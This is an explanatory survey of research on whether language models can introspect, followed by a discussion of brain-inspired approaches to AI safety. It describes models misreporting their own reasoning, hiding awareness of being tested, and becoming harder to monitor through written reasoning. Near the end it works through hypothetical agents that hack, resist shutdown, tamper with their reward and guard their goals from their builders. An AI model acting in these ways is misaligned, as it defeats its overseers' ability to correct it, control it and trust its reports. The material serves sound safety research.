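The researcher chose the concept, so the report's accuracy is easy to check, and comparison with the control trials tests grounding. The model must report the injection before it has written anything about bread, which tests internality because it cannot get the answer by reading its own text. The yes-or-no question also makes the test harder to pass by accident, since a push towards the word "bread" might make a model talk about bread, but it is less clear why it would make the model answer "yes".

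Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, and injecting the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and Claude denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. In another, it noticed the word "amphitheaters" only after writing it in the middle of a denial. Strong injections often produced nonsense.

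In another experiment, similar to the trick with the photographs, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but said it was intentional if Lindsey had also injected the bread vector before the point where the word appeared. This report depended on an internal state but was still wrong about where the word came from.

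Other researchers have repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest of these models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) focused on a smaller one, Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
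|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal suppressed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The studies used different settings, so the table does not rank the models. The Qwen and Llama figures come from the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent replies.

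The last row shows the effect of removing a pattern of activity that makes a model refuse requests. Training seems to teach models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect. Macar's team improved detection even more by training one extra vector and adding it to Gemma's activations. On concepts left out of this training, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Low scores in the original test therefore partly reflect how the models have learned to answer.

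### From the change to the answer

Macar and colleagues traced what happens inside Gemma between the injection and the answer. They used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate part of a layer's calculation with simpler features. Some of these features, which they call gate features, are most active when nothing has been injected, and push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, which act as weak evidence that something has changed. Some of these respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite. Together, the earlier features suppress the gate features, and the model can then answer "Yes".

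Perturbation experiments support this account. When Macar's team injected a concept but returned the leading gate features to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the features' suppressed values into a run with no injection made the model report an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. Restoring the gates had less effect on naming the concept. When the team started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, restoring the gates reduced correct naming from 58 to 46 per cent. Detecting a change and identifying it therefore seem to use largely separate mechanisms.

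Before the training that turned it into an assistant, Gemma lacked this ability and reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, false alarms nearly disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The default "No" appears to come from this later training, so a model's denial is weak evidence that nothing has changed inside it.

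In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a text with ten marked positions and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to name the position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the model's first token, so it had no earlier output of its own to read. They wanted a test that did not depend on transcoders, which only approximate a model, or on a second language model to judge the replies.

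The three models found the right position 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They correctly answered "none" on 89, 63 and 88 per cent of the untouched texts. Performance depended heavily on the labels. For example, with shuffled digits, the Llama model answered "none" on only 13 per cent of untouched texts. The tests used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so other concepts would probably give lower scores.

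Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different position without moving the injection, the models most often named the new position, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. The researchers had caused false reports by interfering with how the model reads its state.

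### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect an injection without knowing its content. Their best evidence comes from the models' wrong answers. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the content, a wrong guess should at least be related to the right one, as "cake" is to "bread".

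Correct answers may not show that the model has access to the content either, because the injected vector itself makes the model more likely to produce the right word. The model named the concept correctly much less often when the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it through the reply. In another experiment, they inserted the concept word into the conversation beforehand as if the model had written it. This helped Qwen name the concept (by up to 18 percentage points) more than it helped it detect the injection (by up to 11). Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation.

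Their controls also show that an injection can itself cause false claims. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, the injection also made it claim to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time and agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16 per cent of the time. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain the whole effect there. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

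In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question even whether models detect the injection itself. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. A simple mechanism that responds to unusually large activations could produce the same reports without representing the model's state as its own.

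Singh's team also tested an earlier method, in which Li Ji-An and colleagues had language models predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. The models did well, but so did a simple classifier that saw only the basic representation of the input words. When Singh's team removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the most common answer. The original result therefore gave no evidence that the models were using information about their own activations.

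Some findings answer part of this criticism. Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference, then its exact opposite. If models detected injections only because the injections pushed them towards "yes" along a single direction, they should detect at most one of the two. They detected both for 23 per cent of the pairs made from easily detected concepts. Zou and colleagues showed that models can locate a change as well as detect one. When they instead placed the concept's name in the text and injected nothing, the models were poor at finding its position. This suggests that the presence of an odd word is not enough to explain the models' success at locating injections, although an odd word may be a milder disturbance than the prompts Singh's team used.

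The rest of the reply is about what counts as introspection. Zou's team accepts that the models may be detecting anomalies, but counts this as introspection if the report is grounded and internal, and does more than put the state directly into words. Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a system that represents its own states as states. Current experiments do not establish this stronger ability. They do show that some models can report an internal change that the text does not reveal, although this is very different from knowing why they gave an answer.

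Newer experiments test whether models can make finer distinctions. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into image-processing models while the models view a plain grey picture. It scores separately whether the model detects an injection, names the concept, and claims the concept is visible in the picture.

### Misreported arithmetic

A model that can detect an artificial change may still be wrong about its ordinary reasoning. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one to estimate the size of the sum and one to find its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

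The sum was right and the method Claude described works, so checking only those two things would have revealed no mistake. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately, by practice. Lindsey's later work on introspection cites misdescribed calculations as a failure of accuracy.

Training can sometimes make a model's choices and explanations agree. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data included the correct choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

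| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the weights its choices implied and the true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the weights it reported and those its choices implied | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The later figure is close to the average for people who reported how they had chosen between homes, though nobody had trained the model to report its weights. The model made good choices long before it reported its weights accurately, and only the largest of the Qwen models tested began to give accurate reports in the main comparison. By then, its preferences had also moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this let the parts of the model that put information into words reach them. Consistent with this, a smaller model reported its preferences better when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers.

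They also looked for a way to recognise accurate reporters without reading the reports. They measured which added weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. This is promising, but all the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the measure might partly reflect some other difference between versions.

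### Reading internal activity from outside

Researchers can also bypass self-reports and translate a model's activations directly. This is useful because the reasoning that models write out before answering is becoming a less complete record of their thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

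*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of a model to translate its activations into words. One copy learns to describe the activations, and the other learns to rebuild them from that description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the better the score. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported this reading.

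A good reconstruction shows that the description contains useful information, but not that every sentence in it is true. The training does not directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle come to use phrases that help with reconstruction but mislead a human reader. The copy that writes the description might also fill gaps with plausible details, as language models do when they describe themselves.

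Simpler tools produce less text, which leaves less room for invented claims. One such tool, the J-lens, lists concepts that a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared an outside tool with a model's own report. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

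| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was available long before the model could report it, and some of it was present even in a network with random weights. Finding an altered sentence or position may therefore be an easy test that reveals little about how well a model can access its reasoning in general. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model received none. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers.

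Outside tools still work when training has taught a model to deny what is happening inside it, but they need full access to the model and make mistakes of their own. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but according to Lindsey's update, they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Agreement between a tool and a self-report is reassuring only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake, which is doubtful when the tool is a copy of the model.

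### Marking a brain-based agent's answers

These disputes are hard to settle partly because nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model. When an agent is built on a known mechanism, its builder can check what it reports against that mechanism. For example, the agent that learned from prediction errors to choose between two slot machines valued the left machine at about 0.6 after three wins and a loss on it, and the other at 0.5. If asked why it plays the left machine again, the agent should answer that it expects more from that machine, and the builder can check this against the two stored values.

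The builder could then lower the left machine's value to 0.3 without changing the agent's record of wins and losses. The agent would now prefer the right machine. If its report depends on the stored value, the agent should say that it expects little from the left machine, despite having won there three times out of four. An outsider who saw only the record would expect the agent to keep favouring the left machine. If the agent's explanation matches the record and not the changed value, the agent is probably inferring its reasons from the record, as the outsider would.

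Real losses provide the control that Singh's team wanted, because three more would lower the value to about 0.3 without any interference. An agent that can report its values should give the same answer when asked what it expects from the left machine, whether losses or interference lowered the value. Only an agent that can also recognise interference should answer differently in the two cases when asked whether someone had changed the value.

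A builder could also use the answer key to train an agent to report more accurately. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains language models made up of many small "expert" networks, only a few of which process each token. The training includes questions such as which expert ranked highest for the word "cat" at layer 17. The true answer is on record, and a random guess among the 256 experts would almost always be wrong. Geiping finds that models can learn to report several kinds of internal fact without losing other abilities.

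The labels have to describe the model as it currently is. Training changes the model, so old labels soon become outdated, and the model can then match them only by guessing from the text. A builder should also keep some internal states out of the training and test the agent on those. Otherwise the agent may learn the expected answers without learning to consult its own states.

Researchers have a ready answer key for an agent's reports about itself only where the builder specified how the agent works. The Modular Agentic Planner's log shows whether its Monitor rejected a move, but each module is a copy of GPT-4, and the log does not show how the module reached its decision. A module's name does not establish what it does either, since training gave the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules different roles in different puzzles. Reports from an agent built from a wiring map would be even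 harder to check, because researchers would first have to perturb the agent to find out what caused its choice.

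## What brain-based agents offer and risk for AI safety

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems useful without making them harmful. They have become interested in the brain partly because people can supervise an agent more easily if they can check its account of itself. Another reason is that humans are the only generally intelligent agents we have experience with. Most people cope sensibly with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean and cooperate with strangers. If researchers understood how brains produce these traits, they might be able to build them into machines.

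People also lie, discriminate and fight wars, so the brain is not an obvious model of safety. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, accept this and recommend choosing carefully which human traits to copy. They assess eight proposals:

| Proposal | Intended benefit |
|---|---|
| Model animals' senses and find out why they are hard to fool | AI that copes better with strange or misleading inputs |
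| Train a virtual animal or person on brain activity and behaviour, and give it a body | An agent with human-like caution and values |
| Simulate a brain in biological detail | The same, by copying the brain itself |
| Write models of human reasoning as explicit programs | Agents whose reasoning people can inspect |
| Fine-tune AI models on brain recordings | AI that represents the world more as people do |
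| Train agents on tasks in roughly the order that animals evolved the abilities | Fewer mistakes that no animal would make |
| Work out what the brain rewards | Better goals for AI |
| Study AI models with the methods of neuroscience | Better checks on what AI models are doing |

Researchers already probe and perturb language models much as neuroscientists probe brains, and Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers have already adopted most of the useful methods from neuroscience. The other proposals need much more work.

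### Borrowing the brain's robustness

Adversarial examples are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool an image-recognition network. People and monkeys are much harder to fool this way, so a network that responded to pictures as a brain does might be harder to fool too.

Mineault and colleagues describe four studies that added brain recordings from mice or monkeys to a network's training, and all four reported gains. In one, the responses of 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex improved accuracy on noisy pictures by 22.5 per cent. But most such studies compared their networks with ordinary ones. The method they need to beat is adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on pictures altered to fool it.

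To make that comparison, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. They trained other networks on a small set of simple patterns, then attacked them:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45% |
| Ordinary training, plus copying the robust network's internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Copying internal activity on top of adversarial training added at most 1 point. In a further simulation with photographs, copying helped less as the researchers added noise to the activity, and eventually stopped helping. Real brain recordings are also noisy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for using brain data directly to make models robust, though they still hope that understanding how brains achieve robustness will inspire better methods.

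Later work gives them little reason to widen that estimate. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examines models that use an artificial network to predict brain responses to pictures. The models predicted the responses about equally well, but those built on standard networks were highly sensitive to tiny changes in the picture. Fitting such a model adjusts only the link between the network and the brain recordings, so any weakness in the network remains.

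A more hopeful result concerns models that handle both pictures and text. These models may accept a false description when a user insists on it, but *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) reports that a closer match to early visual cortex protects them from this kind of manipulation. It also cites a comparison of 118 vision models by Hoak and colleagues. The more human-like models tended to resist altered pictures better, but this depended on how the researchers measured likeness to humans.

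### Training on brain activity

People often can't explain how they avoided a car accident or why a stranger seemed untrustworthy. Brain recordings might capture what people can't explain, so Mineault and colleagues, like Donoso, consider using these recordings to train existing models further.

Cost is the main difficulty. The best text decoding from brain scans in the survey extracted about 7 bits of information a second, while speech carries about 39 and doesn't require paying for a scanner. Brain data is therefore worth collecting only if it contains information that people can't express through speech or behavior.

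Brain recordings of people listening to stories have improved speech models on tasks that depend on meaning. Only one attempt in the roadmap bears directly on safety. It fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral judgements, with no measured benefit. There may have been too little data, or the scans may have added nothing to what the models had already learned from text. The result is consistent with either explanation.

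### Working out what the brain rewards

If researchers knew what the human brain rewards, they could give an agent the drives behind cooperation and leave out those behind aggression. The usual way to investigate a brain's objectives is to train networks on different tasks and see which network best predicts neural activity. This method has become less informative. Scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict the primate visual system, had barely changed in six years on nine datasets. In a study of language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. Those listeners were not translating German, so a network's success at predicting brain activity is weak evidence of the brain's objective.

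Dopamine offers another route, since it roughly signals the prediction error δ. Rearranging the temporal-difference equation gives the reward:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

However, this also requires knowing what the animal expected. Suppose a monkey gets some juice, the trial ends and the error is 0. The juice may be worth 1 to a monkey that expected 1, or nothing to a monkey that expected nothing. An experimenter can find out which by giving the juice unexpectedly. That is much harder with friendship or praise, because an adult has a lifetime of expectations about them. What the brain finds rewarding also changes with its needs and over a lifetime, so there may be no single formula to find. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once thirst has gone.

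Mineault and colleagues name three general bottlenecks: too little data and equipment, no good theory of when brain-like designs make AI safer, and researchers who seldom read work outside their own field. Neural recording capacity is also growing more slowly than AI computing. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At these rates, over five years electrode recordings would roughly double, imaging would grow about ninefold, and AI computing would grow 64-fold to 1,000-fold.

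### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has built a research programme around the brain's rewards. He studies artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks on the same principles as a brain, where AGI means AI that can do everything people can do with their minds. He published a series of essays on this in 2022 and revised them in January 2026, describing the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026).

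Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He thinks it learns "from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless to a young animal and improve only with experience. It builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. Some trigger reflexes, while others calculate the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

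This division would explain why the brain has two visual systems. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird of prey, and mice run from it without learning to. The genome can connect this escape response to the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem with its own input from the eyes, but not to the visual cortex, because it can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent birds.

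Innate drives, in Byrnes's sense, are the parts of the steering subsystem's reward calculation, such as those that make food good when an animal is hungry and pain bad. They differ from goals such as getting out of debt, which depend on concepts that no genome contains. The same learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on what its programmers reward. Byrnes thinks that squirrels and people likewise have similar cortices, and that different innate drives lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and people to learn to seek status.

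A steering subsystem that cannot represent debt or status still has to reward the right thoughts about them. Byrnes proposes that "Thought Assessors" in the learning subsystem make this possible by learning to predict what the steering subsystem will do. He believes, for instance, that an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in a safe setting, as when a parent tickles the baby. An assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. As the child's understanding grows, those patterns come to include peekaboo and eventually an awkward joke at a dinner party, even though the innate circuit cannot represent a joke.

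### Why the wrong drives would be dangerous

An agent would probably need some innate drives, such as curiosity, to become intelligent, but Byrnes argues that it wouldn't need compassion or guilt. He points to sociopaths who understand language, science and other people very well and can explain what fairness requires, but aren't moved by it.

Programmers could therefore build a very capable agent and reward it for whatever they liked. Suppose they reward it for increasing the balance of a bank account. At first it might find good investments. Once it became capable enough, it might borrow money it could not repay or break into the bank's computers, because that money would raise its reward as much as honest earnings would. It would also have reasons to stop people from switching it off, since it could then no longer increase the balance. Agents with very different long-term goals all have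 reason to gain resources and avoid interference, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

Byrnes does not think instrumental convergence is inevitable. It comes from caring about how the world will be weeks or years from now, and an agent could have other kinds of preference. But he expects companies to want agents that get long-term results, and he expects companies that build more cautious agents to lose business.

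Evidence supports parts of this argument. Many AI programs have found loopholes in their rewards, and small groups of hypothalamic neurons control aggression, parenting and social contact in rodents. The existence of clever sociopaths supports the claim that intelligence doesn't require normal social instincts, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent without those instincts would attack its makers. Sociopaths also have human drives that such an agent might lack. The prediction of an attack is an inference from how reward-driven programs behave on a small scale.

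### Two ways to choose an agent's motives

Byrnes sees two broad routes to a safer agent. In the first, builders choose a goal for the agent, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and try to give it that goal directly. They might show it labelled examples of helpfulness and reward it whenever it has that concept in mind. This becomes difficult in cases the examples don't cover, where the agent would have to extend the concept in a way its makers would accept. For example, whether it is helpful to talk a devout person out of a false belief depends on what "helpful" means.

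The other route is to find the circuits behind human social instincts and install an edited version in the agent. Its makers would not know exactly what it would want, but they would know that a similar process often produces decent people. Humans are at least proof that this route can work, whereas nobody has seen a highly intelligent agent under reliable control. But editing the circuits could have unexpected effects. If the sense of fairness grows out of the same reactions as jealousy, an agent edited to remove jealousy might not care about fairness.

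An agent would need a suitable upbringing as well as the instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees as members of the family, and some of the animals later attacked them. Evidence about how humans turn out would also apply only loosely to an artificial agent, which might have no body, run in many copies and have more simulated neurons than a skull could hold. Byrnes recommends working on both routes, since either may fail and builders could combine them.

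He thinks the order of discoveries matters a good deal, because if researchers work out the brain's learning algorithms first, people will be able to build powerful agents before anyone knows how to make them care about others. But he says most neuroscientists who are good at algorithms study the cortex and how rewards change it, and very few study how the brain calculates social rewards.

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that wiring maps could help correct the order. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one individual has learned, as the weights of a trained network do, and reveals little about the learning algorithm. The hypothalamus and brainstem, however, contain hundreds of specialised innate circuits whose wiring explains much of how they work. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more pessimistic about the field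 as a whole, but allows that connectomics might be an exception because it doesn't have to involve reverse-engineering how the brain learns.

### Marblestone's case for studying reward

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, one of Mineault's co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two without much help from the brain, which is consistent with Sutton's "bitter lesson", but have hardly explored which training signals to use. In 2016 he suggested that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals, and he sees Byrnes's theory as a fuller version of that idea.

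Some of his best evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note is closer to the memorised song than expected, and less when it is further away. These error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird's brain therefore generates the reward itself, based on a memory and the social situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This is consistent with each kind training a separate assessor.

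Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put detailed instructions in those regions and left the cortex fairly uniform. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many cell types whether or not the regions help train the cortex.

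*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, proposes a five-year, $150 million programme to map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so differences in their wiring might reveal circuits for social behaviour. Both authors have a stake in the plan, because Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio.

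The comparison would be hard to interpret with one brain per species or sex, because any two brains differ in many ways and most of the differences will be unrelated to sociability. Pair bonding in voles also depends on where the brain has receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, which a wiring map alone would miss. The plan includes labelling cell types and the main neurotransmitters, which would help, but experimenters would still have to switch the candidate circuits on and off in living animals.

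### Objections to the two-part brain

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins among those likely to agree with most of his view. He lists Steven Pinker, Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists among its opponents, who believe that evolution equips the cortex with knowledge or specialised modules.

The size of the genome is often part of this argument. In the roadmap, Anthony Zador estimates that specifying every connection in a human brain would take up to 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount, so it cannot list the connections individually. Both Byrnes's randomly wired cortex and Zador's own view, in which the genome holds compressed rules that give animals useful abilities before they learn anything, would fit within this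 limit. Evidence from newborn animals is also inconclusive. Cells in their visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles, which looks innate, but waves of spontaneous activity in the retina could have trained those cells before the eyes opened.

The theory could survive some innate structure in the cortex, but it would be harder to defend if important motives came from there. Curiosity, for example, might arise from the way the cortex handles its own prediction errors. Byrnes replies that a signal from the cortex still needs some circuit to turn it into reward, and that he would usually count that circuit as part of the steering subsystem. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the claim that all motives come from the steering subsystem harder to test.

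Marblestone admits that nobody has fully worked out the theory, either biologically or as an algorithm, and that testing it would take years and several large mapping projects. If the research succeeded, someone who knew which circuits produce compassion could also leave them out, and a company might do so if it found that ruthless agents earned more.

### What self-knowledge adds

A truthful agent that understood its own mechanism could warn its supervisors that it was pursuing the wrong goal, or explain which experience had changed its behaviour. This would be especially valuable in an agent that never stops learning. Byrnes doubts that outside inspection alone could keep up with such an agent, because its model of the world might have millions of entries, many of them hard to put into words, and would keep changing while people studied it. Developers who paused their agent for each inspection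 would be at a disadvantage to competitors who didn't.

The same knowledge could help an agent tamper with itself. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step for useful work, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent then discovers where the computer stores its reward, and works out that after five steps without reward it could permanently set the stored number to 100. That plan is worth 0.9⁵ × 100 / (1 − 0.9), or about 590.

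Whether the agent would tamper depends on how it compares plans. If it cares about the number it will find in the store, it should tamper. If it judges each plan by how much useful work would result, it gains nothing by tampering. But if the builders wanted to give this second kind of agent a different job, it would judge the change by its present goal and see little value in it. It would then have a reason to protect its goal from them, and if it understood its own mechanism, it would know what to protect.

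Evidence about these risks is indirect. The rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own reward pathways show that an animal can exploit access to its reward without understanding it. People who understand addiction sometimes avoid a drug because they know how it would change what they want. Knowledge of one's own reward system can apparently make tampering with it more or less likely. No experiment described so far has given an agent more self-knowledge and measured whether it tampered more.

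The benefits are only slightly better established. Experiments show that some of language models' reports about themselves depend on their internal states and that training can improve these reports, but they did not test whether the reports helped a supervisor prevent harm. An agent with bad motives could also use its self-knowledge to mislead. Zou's group made models misreport the position of an injected concept by redirecting one or two attention heads, and an agent that can alter itself might do something similar on purpose.

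Builders can reduce the risk by separating reading from writing. For example, the emulated shopper's record of her own neurons could be read-only, and the program that calculates an agent's reward could run on a computer the agent can't reach. This protection is imperfect because a capable agent might find a security flaw, and any agent that learns can change itself by choosing what to experience. Supervisors also need a way to check an agent's reports without relying on its honesty, since honesty is one of the traits they are trying to verify.

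### Whether brain research can matter in time

Some people hope that emulations of trustworthy humans could replace more alien kinds of AI, or supervise them. This looks unlikely to happen before other AI reaches human ability. Today's brain models mostly leave out learning. Synapses change over minutes, hours and days, but the microscopes that can map them work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't watch a particular synapse change. An emulation without rules for how synapses change might behave plausibly for a few minutes but would form no lasting memories. One with slightly wrong rules might gradually become unlike the original person, as people sometimes change after years of taking a drug.

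Advanced AI could speed up the research but not all of the laboratory work. Human neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and a careful team would test the whole procedure on mice before destroying a person's brain to scan it. Even if everything went well, the project could take at least six months after AI became good enough to lead it, and more likely over a year.

A brain emulation would also be expensive to run. Emulating a human brain in detail and in real time might take 10,000 to 40,000 graphics processors, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At about $2 an hour each, 20,000 processors would cost $40,000 an hour, about 200 times as much as a highly paid professional. Emulations might become cheaper, but they would have to compete with AI systems that don't have to work like a brain. They could still be useful if governments agreed to halt other AI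 development for long enough, or if a task required the judgement of a particular person who was no longer available.

Byrnes also thinks it is unrealistic to expect human brain emulation before brain-like AGI, because researchers who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build the AGI sooner. In 2023, he hoped that whole primate brains might be mapped in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer from the Princeton group that helped map the fly brain replied that mapping even a mouse brain would take about a decade, on fairly optimistic assumptions.

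Research on the brain's rewards can proceed without a brain emulation, but its value depends on what kind of AI comes next. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in roughly 5 to 25 years, with wide uncertainty, and thinks that language models will not reach superintelligence first. The test he suggests is whether an AI can found a company and build it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Language models have improved quickly since he wrote this in January 2026, so an argument based on their limits may not hold for long. Marblestone accepts that if sufficiently large language models are enough, AI safety researchers have little to learn from Byrnes's model of the brain.

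That concession may go slightly too far. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning also have to choose rewards, so a better theory of how rewards shape motives could help them. But they can test a new reward on a language model in far less time than it takes to map a vole's brain. Even if work on the five brains had begun at the end of 2026, it would not finish until the end of 2031. The best argument for funding it now is that it is cheap by AI standards, would help medicine anyway, and would matter a great deal if AI progress slowed or changed direction.

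### Whether a simulated brain could suffer

Researchers silence, damage and restart simulated brains as a matter of routine. Nobody is harmed by this unless the simulation can have experiences, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether it can:

| Theory | Present models of a fly's brain | Accurate emulation of a person on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace: information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once | Doubtful | Conscious |
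| Higher-order theories: a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it | Probably not conscious | Conscious |
| Attention schema: people believe they are conscious because of the brain's simplified model of its attention | Probably no such belief | The same belief, for the same reason |
| Integrated information: consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole | Almost certainly not conscious | Almost certainly not conscious |
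| Biological theories: consciousness requires processes found only in living things | Not conscious | Not conscious |

A living fly is a stronger candidate for consciousness than any present model of one. In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects may have a basic form of experience, because their brains combine information about their surroundings, position and needs to guide movement, as the midbrain does in vertebrates. Shiu's model has no needs or position, and most of its neurons stay inactive. Eon's version adds a body, but relies heavily on hand-written rules to connect the model to it. A future model with hunger, learning and a nerve cord would be harder to dismiss, at least for those who accept that a computer program can be conscious.

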